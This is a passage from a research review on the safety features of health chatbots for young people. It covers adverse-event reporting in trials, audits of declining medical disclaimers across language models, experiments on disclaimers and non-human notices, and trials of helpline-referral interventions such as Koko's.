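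Safety reporting was also inconsistent in a review that excluded prototypes. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes only studies that tested fully operational chatbots for under-19s or their caregivers and measured some effect on health. Nine studies qualified, including one with 10,387 adolescents. Safety reporting was better for adolescents, particularly on mental health and other sensitive topics, than for younger children. The review doesn't count individual features, so it has no percentages to compare with Park's, but it makes unfinished software a less likely explanation for the gaps in reporting. Yang and colleagues recommend clear notices that the chatbot is not human and a way for the system to pass a child on to a person.

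Some reviewers have not looked for safety features. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Chatbots for Nutrition and Physical Activity Health Promotion* (Han, Todd and colleagues, 2023) found five chatbots that encouraged adolescents to eat better or exercise more. It compared their conversation, games, personal feedback and tracking of behaviour, but not their safety. This omission matters because an app that has teenagers record everything they eat is likely to attract some who have an eating disorder.

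In one of the studies in Han's review, about two-thirds of the adolescents who used a Belgian prototype stopped asking it questions after it gave them a wrong answer. They were asking about things like breakfast and exercise. If teenagers react the same way when a chatbot misreads a message about self-harm, they won't send the next message, even if a safety feature would have caught it.

### Harm in the effectiveness trials

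Randomised trials could show whether young people come to less harm when a chatbot has safety features, which these counts can't. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 trials with 29,637 participants. The trials covered adolescents and young adults, defined as roughly ages 15 to 39, so many participants were well past their teens. In 18 of the trials (58%), the chatbot had a safety measure, such as a crisis hotline, access to a professional or monitoring for suicidal thoughts.

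In the trials with usable data, people who had used a chatbot were less distressed at the end than those who had not, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate benefit. Feng and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias.

Their review contains much less about harm. Medical trials normally record *adverse events*, meaning anything harmful that happens to a participant, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, whether or not the treatment caused it. Feng and colleagues looked at symptoms, health behaviours, engagement and user experience. They report no adverse events and do not state how many of the trials recorded any. Hawke and colleagues included adverse events on their data extraction form, but their results contain no totals. Park and colleagues found that researchers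 lack established methods for detecting unintended harm from these chatbots. A year later, Yang and colleagues were still asking for trials that assess it.

Recording such events can be simple. Nicol and colleagues asked parents four times in 12 weeks whether their child had been to hospital or an emergency department because of depression or anxiety. One parent reported that a teenager in the Woebot group had visited an emergency department and then gone home. One visit among ten app users is too few to show whether the app made any difference.

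Serious harm would be hard to detect in small trials even if they all did this, and most of the 31 had fewer than 200 participants. If 100 young people use a chatbot in a trial and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, which is far too high to be reassuring. This limit comes from a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a group of 100 would still have roughly a 5% chance of showing no attempts.

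Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to need a safety feature. One study in Hawke's review excluded young people with severe depression or frequent suicidal thoughts, and another excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts. These are sensible precautions when a chatbot is untested, but the results then don't apply to the users who most need a crisis line. In 17 of Feng's 31 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group also dropped out. If those who were getting worse were more likely to leave, the chatbots will look safer than they are.

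The pooled results also do not show whether any particular safety feature works. Feng and colleagues tested whether the benefit varied with seven characteristics of the trials and chatbots, none of which was a safety measure. One of the seven was "reminders", and chatbots that sent them did more to change health behaviour. This is not evidence for disclaimers, because Feng's reminders were prompts to log in or record one's mood, whereas Park's review uses the word for notices that the chatbot is not a human expert.

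To isolate a feature's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign users to two versions of the same chatbot, one with the feature and one without. Feng and colleagues accepted only trials with a control group that did not use a chatbot, so a trial that only compared two versions would not qualify. Where a trial had several chatbot groups as well as a suitable control group, they combined the chatbot groups into one.

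## Medical disclaimers: how often models give them and whether readers heed them

Researchers have compared messages with and without a disclaimer, though nearly always on adults. They have also counted how often general assistants give disclaimers, and by one count some leading models have almost stopped giving them.

### How often a disclaimer appears

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on 500 medical questions. The questions came from what people type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The team also asked models that accept images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They submitted every question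 and image three times to each model.

A reply counted as containing a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and checked by hand. Advice to consult a physician did not count, because it doesn't explain the software's limits.

By this measure, 26.3% of answers from 2022 models carried a disclaimer. The share fell to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

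The years refer to when developers released the models. The team sent all the questions between February and April 2025, so the study compares old and new models but does not record what users saw in 2022. The 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 average comes mostly from one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The clearest decline is at OpenAI, whose rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4, 14.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and zero with GPT-4.5.

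The paper's 1.05% disclaimer rate for images is hard to reconcile with its results for each model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on 3.1% of skin photographs. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers on images roughly halved in two years rather than nearly disappearing.

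Disclaimer rates varied widely by topic. Across all the models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms, 12.6% for mental health, 5.2% for test results, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medication. Questions about medication, such as a boy asking whether he can take two antidepressants today because he forgot yesterday's, were the least likely to get a disclaimer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication.

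Sharma and colleagues could not tell why the rate fell, because the companies do not publish how they build these safeguards. For images, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suggests that companies competing for users may be dropping disclaimers to win more trust.

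A larger audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), found disclaimers more often. The researchers gave 41 models short descriptions of 19 situations, most of them mental health conditions such as depression, bulimia and panic disorder. They wrote each description in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and the person concerned. Each prompt ended with one of five questions: an open request for advice, or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They ran every combination three times on each model and collected 35,055 replies. A language model labelled the replies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

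Overall, 11% of replies carried a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. Among replies to patients or relatives, 14% carried a disclaimer and 95% advised seeing a professional, compared with 6% and 66% among replies to clinicians. Disclaimer rates varied much more between models. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. The table shows the rates for seven models when people described their own problems.

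| Model | Advises seeing a professional | Carries a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |

Some newer models give more disclaimers than their predecessors, and others give fewer. Grok 3 gave none in Sharma's test, but Grok 4.3 gave them in more than half of its replies to patients and relatives in the later audit. Alibaba's rate fell from 91% with Qwen 3.5 Plus to 4% or less with Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal between releases.

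### Why the counts differ

The gap between 0.97% and 11% owes much more to the choice of models than to definitions, since the two teams defined a disclaimer in much the same way. Sharma's average for 2025 covers four models, while the later audit covers 41, a few of which give disclaimers so often that they raise the average. The studies agree on two of the biggest developers. No Anthropic model in the audit exceeded 5% in any of the three voices, and no OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards did either.

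Topic matters too, because the audit dealt only with mental health, where the older models in Sharma's test gave relatively many disclaimers. But medication questions drew the fewest disclaimers in Sharma's test and the most (21%) in the audit. The wording probably explains this difference. Flathers and colleagues asked whether the model would recommend any medication, which sounds like a request for a prescription. Sharma's questions were about side effects and interactions, which a model might treat as requests for facts, although a wrong answer could do just as much harm.

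Measured disclaimer rates depend most on whether a study counts advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and graded the 908 replies on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to seek care. In 97% of the replies, the model advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms got worse. Grok 3, one of the four models, gave explicit or urgent advice to get medical help in 89% of its replies, so the same model can score zero in one study and 89% in another without behaving differently.

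How often chatbots give medical disclaimers can depend on the type of task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested chatbots on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. Three leading models that included them in at least 84% of their written answers gave none in their answers about images.

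Sharma, Flathers and Reis all connected directly to the models instead of using the companies' apps. Their counts therefore leave out any fixed notice an app shows outside the reply, such as a line under the typing box. They also don't reflect the effect of any instructions a company adds to its own app, which could make disclaimers more or less common there.

### Why advice to see a doctor may do more

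A disclaimer describes the software but, unlike an instruction such as "See a doctor today", leaves readers to work out what to do. Research on health warnings gives some support for this distinction. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger.

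All four models in Reis's study also gave more urgent advice when the patient's question was more urgent. Of the 213 replies that urged immediate care, only 15 answered a low-urgency question. Disclaimers are a less useful guide to danger. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no linear relationship between how often answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so a disclaimer was a poor sign of a risky answer. However, Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones.

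The 85% figure for advice to see a professional is less certain than it seems. In the sample checked by hand, human coders found such advice in 74% of replies, while the language model found it in 85%, and two coders agreed on only 77% of replies. Near-universal advice also has a drawback, because if 95 replies in 100 end by suggesting the reader see a professional, a teenager with a slightly low mood may read much the same closing line as one who is in real trouble.

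A 14-year-old also can't follow this advice as easily as an adult. She may need a parent to make the appointment and drive her there, and most young people who ask chatbots for emotional advice have told nobody about it. Helping her work out how to raise the subject with her mother might be more useful than mentioning a therapist again. None of these studies checked whether chatbots gave that kind of help.

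### What disclaimers do to readers

The best evidence that a disclaimer can change people's plans comes from a small experiment with voice assistants. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, recruited 32 adults with an average age of 42. Each read four medication questions aloud to four simulated assistants, which gave answers that clinicians had judged harmful. In one exchange, a person who takes a blood thinner asks what to use for a headache, and the assistant lists aspirin and similar painkillers, which make bleeding more likely. After half of the answers, the assistant added that the information "is not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

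Participants then described what they would do. They chose to contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with a disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without one (6%). The one-sentence disclaimer mentioned a doctor, so it may have worked partly as a referral. Participants also knew they were in a study, and what people say they would do about a hypothetical headache is a poor guide to how they actually behave.

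Participants still said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases, and the paper does not report that the disclaimer reduced this number. They followed it more often when the assistant had first repeated the question back correctly (33 cases) than when it had garbled it (21 cases). Current chatbots rarely garble questions, so their users seldom get this unintended warning.

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 500 American adults, but it tested something more demanding than a disclaimer. All participants saw the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. For 116 of them, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first worked through cards about the risks of language models. Each card gave an example of a bad reply, such as one that assumes a person planning a pregnancy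 has a husband. Some participants saw risks specific to health, and some also read an explanation of why models make such mistakes.

People who had seen the cards trusted AI less for health information. Their average rating was 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the group that saw only the standard line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. The explanations of how models work had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant. None of the cards made people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

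The effect also depended on what people wanted from the chatbot. After reading the cards, participants shifted from chatbots towards ordinary web search for medical questions, by 0.29 standard deviations. For companionship, the cards made almost no difference, and participants still preferred a chatbot to a search engine. This suggests that warnings about accuracy would do little to protect lonely teenagers, because accuracy is not the main concern of someone who wants company.

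Participants in the experiment had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and later write down their thoughts, so the cards were closer to a short lesson than to a disclaimer. No popular chatbot makes its users study a set of cards before they ask a health question. The control group also saw the standard disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether that disclaimer has any effect.

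Other experiments suggest that disclaimers do very little. In *Always Check Important Information!*, Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) tested AI-generated science texts in three experiments. The type of disclaimer did not change how readers judged the text, and in the third experiment a basic disclaimer did no better than none. A statement about AI's strengths made the text seem more credible, but so did a statement about its limitations.

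In Bickmore's interviews, one participant liked the disclaimer because it showed "that you're a real company", and others felt safer with an assistant that gave one. People are used to seeing disclaimers on professional medical products, so they may take one as a sign of quality and trust the assistant more. Another participant dismissed it as a company covering itself. These results weaken the commercial case for removing disclaimers, because a short one may not reduce trust in the company.

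One of the 52 people surveyed in Todkar (2026), *The Transparency Trap*, had a similar reaction, taking a disclaimer as evidence that the AI was aware of its limits. The survey compared small print, bold type, a banner at the top and no disclaimer. The disclaimer for health texts was "This is general information, not medical advice." Placement had no significant effect on how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. However, participants also answered this question when there was no disclaimer, and those answers averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for bold type. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so the ratings are not a reliable measure of influence.

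Labels that identify a text as AI-generated have mixed effects. Reis and colleagues cite research in which people judged medical advice more critically when they believed it came from AI, even though the content was identical. *Disclosure Dilemma* describes the same pattern for health messages. But PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports on an experiment in which the researchers concluded that such labels were unlikely to make much difference to how persuasive a text was. Readers can apparently think less of a source and still be persuaded by it. The labels also tell readers something they might not have known, whereas a teenager using ChatGPT already knows that the answer comes from AI.

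None of these experiments tested teenagers as a group, and there is some reason to expect teenagers to respond differently. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which teenage users were so used to a chatbot that they didn't consciously consider whether it was accurate. A disclaimer might help by prompting them to consider it, or they might be just as used to the disclaimer.

### Repetition and small print

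Several of Bickmore's participants expected to stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it after every answer. The researchers also cite studies in which people paid less attention to warnings on products they knew well. This gradual loss of attention, called *habituation*, is a serious problem for the experiments because they measured responses to a few exposures in one sitting. A teenager who uses a chatbot daily could see the same disclaimer hundreds of times in a year, and an effect like Bickmore's 30% against 6% might disappear within a week.

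Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the question, while Bickmore and colleagues want one only when someone is seeking medical advice that they could act on. The second approach seems more likely to keep people's attention, but it depends on software that can recognise such requests. Qwen 3.5 Plus comes close to Sharma's approach, with a disclaimer in nine out of ten replies. It would rank far above its rivals on a count like Sharma's, but its regular users may have learned to skip the disclaimer.

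Companies can also put a notice where few people will see it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google's AI-written summaries above its search results showed no disclaimer with the medical advice that first appeared on the screen. The warning appeared only after the user clicked "Show more", below all the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type.

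In a comment reproduced by MIT News, Pataranutaporn objected that a disclaimer is most useful when people first receive the information, because it can "disrupt this automatic trust". The experiments only partly support his view, since a basic disclaimer made no difference in Henestrosa and Kimmerle's work even when readers could see it.

Terms of service are even easier to miss. A screenshot of ChatGPT's home page published by WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, shows a large invitation to ask anything and, at the bottom, a notice that sending a message means agreeing to the terms. Flathers and colleagues note that developers often restrict medical advice in their usage policies, yet the models they audited recommended treatments freely. A girl who asks about her panic attacks and gets the name of a drug has no reason to suspect that the developer's policy advises against relying on the answer.

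### Do non-human notices help or hurt?

New York and California now ask companies to remind users that a chatbot is not a person. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University question the idea in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (summarised in Michigan State University, 2026).

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, it adds, and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen the attachment the reminder is supposed to weaken.

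The researchers worry more about lonely users, who may feel worse when a chatbot they turned to because they had nobody else reminds them that it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* also quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot in its reality. The message shows that a young person can understand that a chatbot belongs to a different world and draw a terrible conclusion from that, but it can't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

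Some users' accounts support the argument. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people attached emotional meaning to their conversations while knowing that the other party was artificial. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user said that remembering in low moods that the bot was "entirely fictitious" only deepened the loneliness. But another user in that study had come to see the characters as more real and sentient than intended, and might have benefited from a reminder.

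Some of the teenagers who tried Roo couldn't tell whether it was AI, a script or a live human. Others may know that a chatbot is software but still overestimate it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a "therapeutic misconception", in which simulated empathy leads users to expect more psychological help than a chatbot can give. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot can't care for them in a crisis. A disclaimer would address both misunderstandings more directly than a notice that the chatbot isn't human.

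In *I am here for you*, the only experiment here with minors, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two written conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In the warm version, the chatbot told the pupil, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, more neutral version, it included a reminder that it was not human: "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

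The children felt less close to the chatbot with the notice than to the warm one (2.83 out of 5 against 3.62). They also found it less human-like (3.30 against 4.03) and trusted it slightly less (3.64 against 3.95). Two-thirds of those who expressed a view preferred the warm version, and 14% preferred the one with the notice. Among parents, 29% preferred the notice for their child.

This is evidence that a chatbot's style can reduce the closeness that worries supporters of notices. The effect of the notice itself is unclear, because the researchers also removed the first-person warmth and the promises of support. The children only read the conversations, so the researchers did not measure whether a reminder upsets a child who is confiding in a chatbot, which is the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

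The children who preferred the warm version had poorer family relationships and were more anxious and stressed than those who preferred the notice. The children whose attachment is most worrying may therefore like a blunt reminder least. They might ignore it or move to a companion chatbot that doesn't give one.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of reminding users that a chatbot is not human depends on the subject of the conversation. They do not conclude that chatbots should pass as human, but they want research on how best to word and deliver the reminders. A notice when a teenager first opens an app would clear up confusion like that of Roo's users with little emotional harm. The same notice is more dangerous in the middle of a conversation about having no friends, and a developer who adds one there could at least include the name of a person or service the teenager can contact.

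## The Koko trial: does a helpline referral lead to contact?

A helpline referral is useful only if the user goes on to contact someone, but most studies of referrals don't follow users after the number appears on the screen. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial on a peer-support app called Koko that asked users whether they had tried the services it had shown them some hours earlier. Fewer than half answered, and 44% of those who did said yes.

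The trial was mainly designed to test an addition to the referral called a barrier reduction intervention, a short automated exchange in which users give a reason they would not contact a helpline and receive a response to it. The addition seemed to help, though later trials have made that result look less certain.

### How the trial worked

Koko's users posted short descriptions of stressful situations, and other users suggested less distressing ways to look at them. No clinicians took part. People used Koko in a web browser or through messaging services such as Facebook Messenger and Kik. A character called KokoBot guided them with short messages and buttons.

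Between 10 August and 20 September 2017, 39,450 people signed up. The system randomly assigned each of them to one of two versions of the app when they opened an account. About a quarter never posted anything, and Koko flagged only 1,580 of the 29,304 who did. The trial compared the flagged users, of whom 775 had the version with the intervention and 805 had the version without it.

Koko's crisis classifier flagged posts that suggested a risk of serious, imminent physical harm, from the user's own actions or from abuse by someone else. If the classifier's confidence in a flag was above 95%, the system acted on it automatically. Otherwise, three trained moderators independently reviewed the post, which took a little over a minute on average.

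KokoBot then messaged the flagged users and asked what was troubling them most. They could reply that the software had flagged them by mistake. If they named a serious problem such as suicide or self-injury, KokoBot asked about plans and past attempts. It stopped asking as soon as an answer indicated high risk, so that the helplines would appear without delay. Everyone in both groups saw a list of services for their country and problem. For example, an American with an eating disorder would see the National Eating Disorders Association.

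The control group then carried on using the app. KokoBot asked the other group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Users who chose "very likely" also carried on, because the researchers did not want to delay anyone who was ready to call. The rest saw a menu of five common reasons for not contacting a service, and tapping one brought up a reply of two or three sentences. For example, users who feared that a helpline would send the police would read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

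### Why users did not want to call

Only 21.8% of those asked said they were very likely to use the services. Among the others, who could pick more than one reason, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat, 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals, and 13.7% had no phone.

(The paper also reports that 78.2% of the reluctant users picked at least one reason. That is exactly the share who were reluctant in the first place, so it may be the same number printed twice.)

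A good referral could answer some of these objections in advance. Someone who only wants to chat, or who has no phone line, can still message a text service. A chatbot that gives a teenager only a number to call leaves out the option Koko's users evidently preferred. In both groups, about three times as many reported using Crisis Text Line as reported using a suicide hotline.

The menu did not include users' belief that they weren't really in danger and could handle things themselves, although this was a common reason for avoiding helplines. Before the trial, Koko had asked thousands of users why they avoided them. The researchers coded a random 245 of the answers, and this reason appeared in about 13%. They left it out because they couldn't know whether a particular user was wrong, and telling someone who was right that they were in danger might put them off. That worry is reasonable, but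 it meant the intervention had nothing to offer users who underestimated their danger.

### What users said they did

At least five hours after showing the list, Koko asked users, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Of the 1,580 flagged users, 652 (41.3%) answered. Among them, 48.9% of the intervention group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. This is a relative increase of 23%, or one extra person using a service for every 11 who answered.

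Of the users who said they were unlikely to use a service, 43.3% later reported using one, compared with 69.0% of those who said "very likely". The control group did not say how likely they were to use a service, so there is no direct comparison for the reluctant users. If the control group had the same share of willing users, and those users used services at the same rate, about 32% of its reluctant users used a service. On those assumptions, the intervention raised the figure among reluctant users from about 32% to 43%.

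The results look much weaker if one counts all 1,580 users and assumes that those who did not answer did not use a service. Reported use is then 20.5% in the intervention group and 16.1% in the control group, or one extra person using a service for every 23 in the intervention group. The paper gives the ratio of these percentages as 1.20, but 20.5 divided by 16.1 is 1.27. The corrected ratio is slightly higher than the ratio among those who answered because the intervention group was slightly more likely to answer.

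True use probably lies between the two sets of figures, since some people who ignored Koko's question will have contacted a service, but those who answered may have been more conscientious. Those who answered were also slightly less likely to be at high risk (45.8%, against 50.6% of those who did not answer), so the trial has the least information about the users helpline referrals are mainly meant for.

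### Can the answers be trusted?

The trial relied on self-reports collected by the same app that had recommended the services. The app had urged the intervention group more strongly to use them, so those users may have found it more awkward to admit they hadn't. The word "try" is also vague, since it could mean a long exchange with a counsellor or a glance at a website.

This is a serious concern because, among users who had told KokoBot they were not in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some had been in crisis and denied it. That may be right, but people who weren't in crisis could also have opened a link to see what it was. In about four in ten reports of using a service, the researchers could not tell which one it was.

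It is also unclear which part of the intervention worked, if it did. Users were no more likely to contact a service if they read more of the replies or picked a particular reason. One might expect some such pattern if the replies worked by correcting misconceptions, although the numbers were too small to rule one out. Only the intervention group was asked "how likely are you?", and the question itself may have prompted some people to act.

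Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, which sells safety services to social networks. Random assignment gives some protection against bias, and the trial was publicly registered, but the result needs independent confirmation because it has commercial value to Morris.

The trial's main limitation is that it had no group without a referral. Both groups saw the helplines, so the 39.8% in the control group does not measure the effect of showing them. Some of those users would have contacted a service anyway, perhaps one they already knew. It would be hard to justify hiding helplines from people the software had just flagged as being in danger, which is presumably why nobody has run a trial that does so.

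The same evidence is missing for search engines. Google shows a helpline number above the results for suicide-related searches, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether this has increased helpline use. A company could test this by introducing a new referral one region at a time and asking helplines to count contacts, without denying help to anyone already receiving it.

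### How many of the flags were right

Some of the 1,580 flagged users did not need a helpline, and the paper probably underestimates how many. The researchers had tested the classifier on more than 10,000 posts labelled by trained people. It flagged 64% of the crisis posts (sensitivity) and did not flag 98% of the others (specificity). In that sample, 90% of its flags were correct.

The 90% depends on how common crises were among the test posts. The other published figures imply that they made up between a sixth and a fifth of the sample, which is far more than one would expect on a live app. Suppose instead that 5.5% of posts are crises. Out of 10,000 posts, the classifier would then produce these results:

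| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis posts | 352 | 198 | 550 |
| Other posts | 189 | 9,261 | 9,450 |
| All posts | 541 | 9,459 | 10,000 |

Only 352 of the 541 flags, or 65%, would be correct.

The 5.5% figure is realistic for Koko. At that rate the classifier would flag 5.4% of posts, and in the trial Koko flagged 5.4% of the users who posted. When KokoBot asked the flagged users, 65.5% confirmed that they were in crisis, almost exactly the calculated share.

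The close match is partly luck. The calculation covers only the classifier, and the human moderators who reviewed uncertain posts should have removed some of the false alarms. Nearly half of the users who did not confirm a crisis said they had been writing about someone else, who may well have needed help, and others may have denied a real crisis. Even so, the true share of false alarms among flagged users was probably higher than the roughly 9.5% the researchers expected from the test sample.

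Uptake is low partly because some of the people referred to a helpline don't need it. If a boy posts that an exam has destroyed him and the software sends him a suicide hotline number, he is right not to call.

The classifier's misses are more worrying. It would overlook 198 of the 550 crisis posts, so more than a third of those users would never see the helplines. The moderators apparently reviewed only posts that the classifier had already flagged, so they could not have caught these. Improving detection might therefore do at least as much to get people to a helpline as adding Koko's intervention. Raising sensitivity from 64% to 90% would increase the number of contacts by about 40%, provided the newly detected users contacted services at the same rate as the others.

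### The Dutch helpline trial

The best independent test of Koko's idea found no effect on people's behavior. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% then visit the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried to raise that share in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*.

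In late 2022 the researchers recruited visitors aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already likely to contact the helpline. They randomly assigned 610 to a barrier reduction intervention and 612 to the usual advice. Both groups first chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read a general text encouraging them to get in touch. The intervention group read a reply to the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

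Among those who finished, a smaller share of the intervention group (33.1%) than of the control group (35.7%) pressed the helpline button, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect an effect like Koko's. Koko's intervention increased the odds of reported use by about 45%, while the Dutch results are compatible with an increase in odds of at most 18%.

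The tailored replies did raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging. It could also be a reason for caution about Koko's result, because it shows that this kind of message can change what people say without changing what they do straight away. However, the Dutch trial recorded only what people did in the first few minutes. Someone who pressed "exit" might have called later, and the researchers could not check because the helpline is anonymous.

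Both trials could be right. The Dutch control group also had to give a reason for not calling, whereas Koko's control group did not. If the useful part of the exchange is being asked for a reason, and not the answer, both Dutch groups received it and the trial would have found no difference between them.

The button may matter more than either. About a third of both Dutch groups pressed it, even though the researchers had excluded the people most likely to call, while fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers reach the contact page. The comparison isn't fair, because study volunteers are unusual and 36.8% of these dropped out before the end. But a chatbot could easily offer a final screen that makes the user choose between leaving and getting help.

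The reason people chose most often, at 27%, was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko had left a similar reason off its menu. The Dutch researchers did write a reply to it, so the omission can't fully explain why these interventions have limited effects.

### Two more tests

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of a similar intervention on social media, where many platforms automatically show a hotline to anyone who searches for or posts about suicide. Zuromski and colleagues cite it alongside the Koko trial as evidence that gently challenging people's reluctance can get more of them to use a service. Morris, Koko's co-founder, co-authored both of the studies with encouraging results.

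The most discouraging result comes from a group that included the other two Koko researchers. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted the intervention for 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For two weeks, they answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, a scripted tool called ResourceBot offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using one, and responded to the reason they gave.

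ResourceBot was sent 221 times to 36 people. They opened it and responded 192 times, which is high for a tool of this kind. An hour later, they received a follow-up survey on whether they had used a crisis service. Nobody reported using one in the 165 completed surveys. In separate daily surveys, participants reported one call to a crisis line during the two weeks.

Participants could open a list of the services at any time, and on 199 occasions they selected one to read about. SnehAI's figures for visits to its helpline page could easily reflect the same pattern, with many people looking and hardly any calling.

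In 46% of the follow-up surveys, they said they hadn't thought a service would help, and in 42%, that they had handled things themselves. These reasons were not misconceptions that a few sentences could correct. Many knew what they were turning down, since a third of the participants had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. Telling such people that helplines are helpful is unlikely to work, and they might reasonably feel ignored.

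ResourceBot's participants differed from Koko's users in ways that make a result of zero contacts less surprising. They were older, with an average age of 35, and most had received therapy. The trigger threshold was also very low, so many were probably not in an acute crisis. The study shows that people can engage with this sort of exchange day after day without ever contacting anyone, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot made any difference.

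### Referrals from general assistants

All of these tools were scripted. The closest evidence on ChatGPT and similar products comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which used a written survey to collect accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. It found, as mentioned earlier, that no user had called the line a chatbot suggested. The researchers interviewed clinicians and mental health advocates, but not the users.

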